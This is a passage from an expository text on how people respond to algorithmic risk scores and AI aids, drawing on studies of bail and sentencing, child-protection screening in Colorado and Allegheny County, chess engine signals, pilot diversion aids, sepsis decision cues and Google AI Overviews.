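The weakest part of the design is that it estimates the decision-makers' perceived risk from other people's predictions. The predictors, unlike the decision-makers, could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, which gave them more reason to follow the score. If the decision-makers lowered their risk estimates less than the predictors did, they would look more cautious than they were. The almost unchanged rejection rate for loans fits this explanation.

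Green and Chen reply that the score would have had to push the two groups in opposite directions. Among applicants whose average predicted risk fell, the rejection rate rose for almost half. But if the decision-makers had largely ignored the score, chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half the applicants. The decision-makers did not ignore it completely, since larger falls in predicted risk tended to go with larger falls in rejection. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that more accurate predictions did not lead to more loans than it does about why.

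Averages may also exaggerate the change in the bail setting. Suppose participants detain anyone whose risk they estimate at above 50%. Without a score, half of them estimate a defendant's risk at 30% and half at 90%, so half choose detention. With a score, they all estimate it at 60%, so all choose detention. The group looks more sensitive to risk, even though the average estimate is still 60% and nobody has changed their limit. Green and Chen considered a related explanation, that the score made people surer of their estimates, but found no reliable difference in participants' reported confidence.

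### Judges with real scores

People recruited online have no legal training, and nobody goes to jail because of their answers. Green and Chen accept that their results do not directly show how experts make real decisions. But they argue that judges and financial professionals are also susceptible to how a choice is framed, and that experiments with lay people can reveal problems before a tool affects anyone. They also cite a simulated sentencing experiment with 340 judges, in which a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. That experiment did not separate the judges' estimates of risk from the weight they gave it, though, and lay people and judges could share a bias without responding equally strongly to a score.

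A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with real court commissioners. For a random half of cases, the commissioners received the scores and a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. About three-quarters of defendants could leave without paying bail, whether or not the commissioners received the scores.

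This overall figure can hide changes in opposite directions. In the final results, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. This resembles the greater sensitivity to risk in the bail experiment, but the trial did not measure perceived risk. The commissioners may simply have learned that these defendants were riskier than they had thought.

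The trial found no measurable change in racial fairness, unlike the online experiment, and no change in new crime, missed court dates or days in jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from the same trial and found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate. Decision-makers went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient.

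In Utah, by contrast, judges were usually harsher than the same tool's recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in which judges released 24% of defendants without cash bail when they saw the assessment and 18% when they did not. A risk score therefore does not always make judges more cautious. Its effect depends partly on how strict they already are and on what the tool recommends.

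Judges may also keep pursuing aims that conflict with a score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where courts began using scores to identify low-risk, nonviolent offenders who could receive an alternative to prison or jail. An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), reports that offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above the cut-off. Yet fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

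Age was a major reason for the disagreements. Young offenders have high risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of prison or jail would have risen by 15 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. The scores made sentences depend more on risk, but because the judges did not always follow the recommendations, the relative increase for young offenders was only four points.

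### A recommendation can change the cost of a mistake

Kentucky is a closer test of whether a tool can affect a judge's decision without changing the prediction. Its judges already received risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same. A defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*.

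In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases on either side of this line before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to release defendants near the line without money bail. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges would have known were low-risk without a score.

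Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. This would be like lowering L in the simple rule for loans, so the official accepts more risk. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, which would likewise change their decisions without changing their predictions.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest a similar explanation for an unexpected result in Virginia. The state introduced a risk score for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences fell on average. Judges told the researchers that they faced more criticism for releasing someone who reoffended than for imprisoning someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges from such criticism.

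Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares bail decisions before and after judicial elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates among defendants changed little.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this kind of behaviour by adding a personal penalty for errors that go against a recommendation. In the model, people respond too strongly to recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a tool withhold its recommendation when the right decision is least certain.

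### When more weight on risk would help

Giving risk more weight can improve decisions if judges have been neglecting a risk that the law tells them to consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of judges whose bail decisions were supposed to depend only on the risk of flight or rearrest. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm that chose whom to release could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. In those simulations the algorithm replaced the judges' decisions, and judges who only receive a score might not achieve the same reductions.

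Judges may disagree with a score because they have better information, but many do not seem to use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Relying more on the score would probably help the weaker judges, but it might lead the better ones to ignore useful facts.

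Yet a judge who departs from a score is not necessarily making a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) argue that earlier research may have counted leniency towards young people as poor prediction when judges were pursuing another aim. Giving more weight to risk would lower crime but undermine that aim, and judges cannot tell from the score whether this is worthwhile.

The decision also has to be able to reduce the risk. Suppose cash bail would leave one defendant's risk of a new crime at 60% but lower another's from 30% to 5%. A judge who looks only at risk would impose bail on the first, although it would help only with the second. Imai, Shin and colleagues therefore propose evaluating decisions by what would happen under each option, including the harm of unnecessary bail. Griffin and colleagues estimate that in Dane County, bail would deter only about 5% of arrested people from misconduct.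 They also found that the scores were poor at distinguishing people who later missed court dates from those who did not. Giving such scores more weight could increase the use of bail without preventing much crime.

Greater caution about loans could be reasonable if defaults used up money needed for later applicants. But the programme exists to lend to people whom banks consider too risky, and the participants without a score already overestimated that risk. An agency could use the score to correct those estimates and set the acceptable risk of default separately, so that officials would not change it without noticing.

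## Risk scores in child protection meetings

Child protection workers in Colorado decide in teams, whereas the participants in Green and Chen's experiment read short profiles and decided alone. The teams discuss each case and take notes, so researchers can study their discussions as well as their decisions. Two Colorado counties introduced similar risk scores from 1 to 20 and chose at random when a team would see one.

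The results seem to conflict. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) found that children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams had access to the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recorded meetings in the other county, Douglas County, and found that the score hardly ever changed a decision.

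### From a phone call to a decision

A case starts when somebody, often a teacher, police officer or doctor, calls a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, one of the largest in Colorado, a team of about five workers usually reviews the report on the next weekday morning. They look up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the criminal justice system, read the allegation aloud and write the main points in a shared document. They discuss the case until they all agree whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of children. Some of the other families receive voluntary services, but many never learn that anyone reported them.

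Teams have only minutes for each case and cannot investigate every family. If they pass over a child in danger, the abuse may continue. An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, and it takes time that another child may need.

In this trial, the team opened the tool after hearing the allegation read out and before discussing it. For a randomly chosen group of families, the tool showed a score for each child and emphasised the highest one. For the other families, it showed no score and the team had its usual discussion. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group.

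Teams in Douglas County worked in a different order. They spent an average of three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on a first discussion. They opened the score only after reaching an initial assessment, and were instructed to consider it in the final decision.

### What the score predicts and what it leaves out

The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand helped develop both tools. Each estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. This differs from the chance that somebody is abusing the child, but removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records.

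The chance of removal rises unevenly with the score. In Grimon and Mills's county, it is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, so the last five steps add far more risk than the first 14. Workers in both counties could see these percentages, but they seem to have discussed only the scores.

The model relies mainly on the household's earlier contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which workers must investigate by law. A child with a long history may get a high score even if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Workers learned from examples like these not to decide on the score alone.

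Workers already had access to nearly all the information that goes into the score, so its main use is to combine hundreds of details into one number. It does this fairly well, with an AUC (the measure used for mammogram readers) of 0.76.

### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports over 17 months. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, and they may have looked at it in other cases without recording it. Grimon and Mills compared the two groups' later hospital records, counting every child in the score group whether or not the team had used the score.

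The score group had about 13 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the control group, a difference of 21%. This figure is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.068).

Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046). All six measures were lower in that group, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. They had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results.

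Programming errors also disrupted the random assignment. The researchers left out 238 children whose original group assignment was overwritten, and adjusted for a later error that gave some larger families a higher chance of getting a score. The trial is good but not conclusive evidence that the score helped children.

Teams that had the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate at each level of the score. They did not investigate more children overall, so they had not simply become more cautious, as people did in the simulated loan decisions. They also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Among the children who were not investigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group, which suggests that teams with the score passed over fewer children in danger. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children investigated in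 the score group, compared with 6% in the control group. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not influence what they found.

Risk scores can help a team find more children in danger without changing the share of high-scoring children it investigates. In an invented example, a team reviews 100 children with high scores and investigates 30 of them, whether or not it sees the scores. Of those 30, 15 are in danger when the team doesn't see the scores and 20 are when it does, so five more children in danger get a visit.

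A high score is also not always a reason for another visit. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much a new investigation would help as well as how high the risk was. The same distinction applies to bail decisions when a defendant is high-risk but cash bail would do little to lower that risk.

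The score helped mainly in difficult cases. When the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", harm was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the score. Harm did not differ in the other cases. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more.

Access to the score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated. With the score available, the gap was about two points. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

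The trial could not test whether teams would have done better by following the score more closely, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would not have selected would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even so, they found that the algorithm alone would have done no better than the teams with the score, unless an investigation reduces harm by an implausibly large amount.

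### What the notes reveal about attention

To find out how the score might have helped, Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' discussion notes. They first used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar wording, to identify 131 topics in notes from about 11,000 reports. They then trained a model to predict from a note's topics whether the team had access to a score, and tested it on notes that were not used in training.

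The model's AUC was about 0.55, only a little better than guessing. The score therefore changed the notes, but only slightly.

The topics are hard to interpret, so they do not show what changed. The researchers therefore made two lists of words related to subjects the score might bring to mind, and counted how often at least one word from each list appeared.

| Subject | Examples of words counted | Without score | With score | p-value |
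|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family structure | "sibling", "kids", "custody" | 59.2% | 63.3% | 0.059 |
| Time and changed circumstances | "new", "current", "prior", "immediate" | 65.1% | 69.4% | 0.039 |

Words about time increased mainly in discussions of children with middling or high scores, who usually had a history with the agency. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams shifted their attention to information that complements the score. Once the team had a summary of a family's past, it may have spent more of the discussion on who had custody now or whether the new report described a change for the worse.

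This is plausible, but the word counts do not firmly support it. The list of time words includes "prior" and "hx" (history), and the score is based mostly on history. A note about a "new injury" and a note about "prior reports" both count, although only the injury is missing from the score. So the increase could mean that teams talked more about the past. The tool also listed every child in the report, which may have prompted note-takers to mention siblings. Custody is closer to the kind of information the score lacks, but the researchers counted it together with words such as "kids".

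Grimon and Mills call this evidence suggestive. Notes also leave out much of what people say, and a word in the notes does not show how much weight the team gave the subject. A more direct test would count only details from the new allegation, such as a fresh bruise or something the caller saw.

Grimon and Mills also suggest that the score may have saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history. It probably did not save much searching, because teams had apparently written down the main details before they opened the tool, and their discussions were not measurably shorter. It may still have helped them make sense of what they had found. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, reminded teams to think about the family's history.

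### Explaining away a score in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of 41 meetings, which are a fuller record than notes. Teams discussed 207 reports in these meetings, and only some of the teams had access to the risk score.

When the score matched the team's assessment, workers acknowledged it and moved on to the next report. One worker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

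Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated the workers, who had to decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as useless. The percentages on the screen could have helped if teams had set a level of risk above which they would lean towards investigating, but the researchers never saw a team do this.

Workers discussed a score most when it conflicted with their decision, but they usually looked for reasons the score was wrong instead of reconsidering. Sometimes they argued that the score relied too heavily on the past. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the earlier concerns. Others thought that the tool gave too much weight to a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. In one case, workers suggested that earlier allegations against a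 biological parent had inflated the score, although the child was now staying overnight with a step-parent.

Many of these objections were reasonable, because the score leaves out the current allegation and much of the family's situation. But it leaves out the same information when it matches the team's judgment. A low score doesn't measure the seriousness of a new allegation, so it should not have reassured a team that had misjudged the allegation. Workers questioned only the scores they disagreed with, so they used the tool more to confirm their decisions than to check them.

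Some objections were also based on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Their three hours of training had not covered the technical details, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Two decisions did change, both after the score led workers to look again at evidence they already had. One team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. Another team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker felt uncomfortable with closing the report, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation.

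Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). This fits their account but is weak evidence that the score had no influence. The sample was small, and the result is consistent with a ten-point rise in the score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation or cutting them by more than half. Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and investigation rates, in a county where the score seems to have helped children.

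### Why the two counties might differ

| | Grimon and Mills's county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When teams saw the score | After the allegation, before deliberating | After a first assessment |
| Record of the discussion | Written notes | Transcripts |
| Evidence on children's later health | Hospital records | None |
| Chance of removal at a score of 20 | 48% | 35% |
| Relationship between score and investigation | Almost none | None found |

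The order of the meeting is one possible explanation. A team that sees a high score before deliberating can use it to decide what to ask about, but a team that has already reached an assessment may treat the score as an objection and defend its position. Teams in Grimon and Mills's county also had no earlier decision that the score could overturn, so any influence would have been part of the discussion and harder to see.

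Showing the score late, as Douglas County does, also gives workers some protection from a misleading score. Pesapane's advice that radiologists read the images before opening the AI's output offers similar protection. But workers who see the score late may also dismiss one that should have made them think again.

Nobody has tested whether it made a difference that teams saw the score before or after they deliberated. Neither trial varied the order, and the counties differed in other ways. The Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool arrived, when workers knew little about it and knew that researchers were filming them. In the other county, workers knew what information the tool used, and supervisors could still explain its limits correctly at the end of the trial. An agency could test this by randomly assigning teams to one order or the other, then comparing both their discussions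 and the children's later health.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The Douglas County recordings come from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers with access to the score in that trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and no more likely to investigate low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter, but that the trial was too weak to detect effects on children's later outcomes. This was because the pandemic had disrupted it and because access to the score depended on the team and the day, so workers might discuss the same family with a score one month and without one the next. Children in Douglas County may have benefited in ways the trial could not detect, and the benefit in the other county may be smaller than Grimon and Mills estimate.

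Effects may also change as workers get used to a score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk cases and had no clear effect for high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even as teams consulted the tool more often. Workers may have learned to anticipate the scores, or opened them out of routine and paid them little attention.

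This comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial because morning and afternoon meetings may have differed before the tool arrived. The researchers could not check this because the time records were faulty. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial. In that trial, the benefit was about the same for children who entered during the first three-quarters of the sample. It disappeared for the last quarter, but those children had little time to appear in hospital records before the study ended.

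### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

In the Colorado meetings, nobody knew for certain whether a score that workers dismissed was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made the tool show some scores that were known to differ from the ones it should have calculated. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 10,946 reports from the first 17 months after the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

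Hotline workers there decide individually which reports to investigate. The tool shows them the higher of two scores, one for the risk of removal and one for the risk of another report. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, as if a family had no record of a particular kind. Most of the resulting errors were small.

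Workers did respond to the tool. Among cases that should have required a supervisor's approval, the share investigated rose from 65% before the tool arrived to 77% afterwards. Among the rest, it fell from 61% to 49%.

Yet workers followed miscalculated scores less often than correct ones. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, after adjustment for the correct score, the type of allegation and other factors. If two families should both have scored 15 but the screen showed 10 for one of them, workers who relied only on the screen would have investigated that family less often. Investigations of families whose displayed scores were too low were also more likely to end with the county offering services or reopening an earlier case, so the extra attention seems to have been justified.

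The fault did not affect families at random, which limits what the comparison can show. Families whose scores were too low were probably at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. Workers might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores. Fogliato and colleagues therefore have good evidence that workers used other information, but not that the wrong scores did no harm.

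The results were less reassuring when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers seemed to investigate these cases more often than similar ones, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. Workers may have followed the tool's mistake (a commission error) because going against it took an extra step. With only 41 such cases, the pattern could also be chance.

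Throughout the fault, workers still had the caller's account and the correct records, and many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. They could recognise a serious case without noticing that its score was wrong. The students who accepted wrong diagnoses in the simulated life-support plant could also open the correct readings, but they had learned the task only days earlier, and the aid's diagnosis covered the whole task. Hotline workers had to listen to an allegation that no score included, so they had a reason to look beyond the tool in every case.

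## Chess moves and flight diversions: answers compared with cues

Unlike the hotline workers in Allegheny County, a person who receives a complete answer may have no reason to look beyond it. An aid can also give only a cue, for example by pointing out that a decision is important, and leave the person to make it. Chess is a good setting for comparing the two because chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human and can measure the quality of every move.

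In a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared giving chess players answers with giving them cues. About 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals, played full games, and 36 of them held official master titles. In some games, an aid revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it flagged such moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, the players had no help.

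### Effects on the signalled move and later moves

| | Quality of the signalled move | Time spent on it | Moves that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action signal | Improved most | Short | More mistakes and longer thinking |
| Attention signal | Improved less | Longer | Stronger play |

Both kinds of signal were better than no help, so the later mistakes did not cancel out the benefit of receiving the best move. The researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

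The attention signal, which warns that a position is critical, helped experts more than less experienced players, probably because the warning helps only someone who can find a good move by thinking longer. Even experts gained more from the action signal, which reveals a move, but the attention signal gave them over 70% of that benefit.

An attention signal also identifies critical moments for the player, which is a chess skill in itself. A player who waits for the signal may stop looking for such moments. The signals in this experiment were highly accurate. With a less reliable aid, players might play carelessly in critical positions it failed to flag, much as radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

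### A good move without a plan

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect. They think the revealed move interrupts the player's flow of thought and reduces effort, leaving the player less prepared for what comes next. One participant told them, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

A related explanation is that the player receives a move without the plan behind it. Suppose the best move is to give up a knight to expose the opponent's king. The sacrifice works only if the player then checks the king with the queen and brings a rook into the attack. A player who found the sacrifice unaided has probably already worked out these moves and the opponent's likely replies. A player who received it from the aid has one knight fewer and still has to find the attack. If they retreat the queen instead, they have lost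 the knight for nothing, even though the advice was correct.

In terms of action regulation theory, an aid that recommends a move supplies an action but not the sub-goal it serves, so the player has nothing to test the next position against and cannot tell whether the attack is progressing. With an attention signal, the player has to form the sub-goal and the plan. This takes longer and may produce a worse move, but the plan remains useful for several moves.

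The thinking times fit this explanation fairly well. Players slowed down once the help stopped, perhaps because they were doing the analysis they had skipped. If they had only become lazy, they would probably have played the next moves quickly too. Some of the extra time could have been time saved on the revealed move, if the games were timed, but that would not explain the extra mistakes.

### Did the best moves lead to harder positions?

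The revealed moves may also have led to harder positions. Longer thinking would be a sign of this. AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions* reports that an analysis of professional tournaments found faster moves were better on average, even among moves by the same player against the same opponent. Players may have decided quickly when the right move was easy to see and spent longer on positions they found difficult.

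A chess engine chooses its move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. A knight sacrifice that is best under that assumption may be a poor choice for an amateur, who would do better with a quieter move that leaves fewer ways to go wrong. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people with different ratings (a measure of playing strength) play and how their games end. The model could then pick the move with the best expected result for a player of a given rating.

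The researchers recruited 20 players through local chess clubs. Each played 30 games from a mid-game position, just after one of three moves: the model's choice, a human's move, or the best move according to the engine Stockfish. They then played on without help against a computer opponent that imitated human play. Players rated below 2000 did reliably better after the model's choice than after either of the other moves. For players rated above 2000, the model's choice had no advantage over Stockfish's.

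None of these players had chosen the move themselves, so they all started without a plan, and the differences in their results must have come from the positions. This is good evidence that an engine's best move can leave weaker players in a position they handle badly. The missing plan may still matter, since a position may be hard because its plan is hard to find.

Narayanan and colleagues also selected positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20% over both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play. Such positions are unusual. In games simulated from random positions, the model's choice improved the win rate over Stockfish's by more than 2% for players rated 800 and by about 0.3% for those rated 2400. If the critical moments in the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues were more like the random positions, difficulty would explain little of the later decline, but it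 could explain much more if they were mostly sharp positions with one narrow path to an advantage.

The attention signals provide some evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. They also improved the signalled move, so players who received them presumably found the engine's choice, and reached the positions that follow it, more often than players without help. If those positions were the main problem, their later play should have suffered too, but it improved. However, the extra thought that the signal prompted may have outweighed the added difficulty.

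A more direct test would compare players who reached the same position, some by finding the best move themselves and others by receiving it. Those who found it might be stronger players, so the comparison would have to control for rating. Another test could give some players the best move along with the idea behind it. If the missing plan is the main problem, these players should make fewer mistakes afterwards than players who receive only the move. The decline should be much smaller among masters than among amateurs if difficulty is the main problem.

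All these effects are on the next moves of the same game, so they are not evidence of a lasting loss of unaided skill, which the colonoscopy studies tried to measure.

### Choosing an airport for a diversion

An airline crew faces a similar problem when it has to divert, or land somewhere other than planned, for example because bad weather has closed the destination or a passenger needs a hospital. The pilots have to consider distance, fuel, weather, runway length and what help is available on the ground. Their choice also commits them to further steps, including a new route, a descent and an approach to an airport they may not know well.

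One kind of aid recommends an airport to divert to after a problem occurs. The pilot starts with that answer and checks whether the weather is acceptable and the runway long enough. Another kind supports the pilot's own reasoning from the start of the flight, for example by showing which airports are within reach and flagging worsening weather at one of them. The pilot may then have ruled out two airports before anything goes wrong.

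Suppose a passenger has a stroke, and the aid recommends the nearest airport with a suitable runway. Another airport, ten minutes further on, is close to a hospital that can treat strokes. If the aid has no data on hospitals, its recommendation is correct by its own criteria and gives the pilot no reason to ask about hospitals. A pilot who has been comparing the airports may be more likely to ask. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues on how pilots might still benefit from a system that they know cannot capture every nuance of their decision.

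Continuous support gives pilots the same kind of head start as Bainbridge's operators who came to work early, but it also requires them to follow information about airports on many flights that never divert. A fair comparison of decision times has to include this earlier work. If timing starts only when the passenger falls ill, continuous support will look faster than it is. Time alone is also a poor measure of what the pilots did. Two pilots may each take a minute, one to confirm the recommended airport and the other to compare three. A record of the airports and weather reports they opened would distinguish the two strategies.

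In some emergencies, supporting the pilot's reasoning would take too long. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a warning system that tells a pilot how to turn to avoid a mid-air collision, when a delay would do far more harm than some confusion afterwards. Bainbridge made a similar exception for plant failures that develop within seconds.

### Information that supports a doctor's reasoning

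Doctors who treat sepsis usually have more time than a pilot on a collision course, but there is often no clear right answer. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Fluids can raise a patient's low blood pressure, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs. Drugs that raise blood pressure also have risks, such as an irregular heartbeat. Doctors don't know whether it is better to start these drugs early or to give fluids first.

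Sivaraman and colleagues studied how different kinds of AI information affect these decisions. They treat a screen as a collection of "reasoning cues", pieces of information from an AI that may each influence the doctor's thinking. A recommended treatment is one cue. Others include what is unusual about the patient and what other doctors did in similar cases. On one of their screens, the doctor selects a treatment plan and then sees the estimated risk that the patient will need a second drug and how often similar patients received that plan. The doctor has to propose a plan before seeing the AI's information about it, whereas a chess player is given a move.

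The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they decided on complex cases with eight types of cue. The cues affected reasoning in different ways, such as helping physicians resolve a contradiction in the case, leading them to consider an alternative or making them favour a particular plan. Physicians valued a cue when it concerned the part of the decision they were working on, fitted their current goals and added to what they already knew, so a correct warning about something obvious was of little use to them.

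These results describe how physicians reasoned and what they found useful, so they don't show that any of the cues would save more patients. People who have to explain their thoughts may also reason more carefully than they would on a busy ward. But the findings help explain why experienced users may get little from a tool that is usually right. If the tool does best on straightforward cases, which experts can already manage, it adds work there and helps less with difficult ones.

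### Summaries that change when people stop searching

Even a tool that recommends nothing can change how long people search. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options, uncovering information about them one piece at a time and deciding when they had seen enough. They could write notes and ask a chatbot to summarise them. The "gist" version of the chatbot gave the main point of the comparison, while the "verbatim" version kept the specific details. After each summary, the chatbot asked participants what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know.

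Participants made more accurate decisions with the chatbot than without feedback, especially when they could not predict whether the next piece of information would be useful. They were also more confident. The gist version helped them combine information more efficiently, and they tended to do less unnecessary searching, though this pattern was only descriptive. The verbatim version led them to explore more.

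A summary can therefore change how people approach a task without favouring either option. A gist saves effort but may leave out a detail that would have changed the decision. A detailed summary includes more of the evidence but may encourage people to keep searching after it has stopped being worthwhile. The summaries alone may not explain the improvement over no feedback, because writing notes and answering the chatbot's questions could also have helped people think.

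### Adapting the help to the person

No single form of help was best for everyone in these studies, so a tool might do better by adapting to its user. Narayanan and colleagues simulated a simple version of such a tool for chess. It estimated how much a different move would improve the player's expected result, and intervened only when the improvement exceeded a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduced frequent help to a few important corrections.

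When the assistant stepped in rarely, moves suited to the player's own level worked better than Stockfish's. Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the assistant stepped in often enough, because it was then more likely to make the follow-up moves too. For players rated 800, moves suited to their level kept their advantage even when the assistant chose as many as half of the moves. For players rated 2400, that advantage ended at about one move in 20.

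In the simulations, the computer players always accepted the advice and never changed how hard they thought because of it. Human players might start to wait for the next correction, or reject a move they did not understand. The threshold is also based only on the expected result of the game. A tool meant to keep people thinking would also need to measure their later unaided moves, and might sometimes flag a position even when telling the player the move would score more points.

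## Web search with AI answers

In Quan and Chin's experiments, a chatbot's summaries affected how long people kept searching. Search engines now place similar summaries above their search results. Someone who used to open and compare two or three pages can now read a paragraph an AI has composed from such pages. This can save time, but readers who don't open the sources may miss disagreements between them.

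### Fewer clicks on pages with a summary

Google introduced its summaries, called AI Overviews, in 2024. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an overview.

People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to other pages. The researchers counted a session as over when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so the person may have found the answer, given up or switched to another program.

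These figures show a correlation. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the same browsing data, reports that 60% of searches beginning with a question word produced an overview, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound will probably stop once they see the number anywhere on the page, while someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit its website. If searches like the one about ounces are more likely to produce an overview, pages with overviews will get fewer clicks even if nobody reads the overviews.

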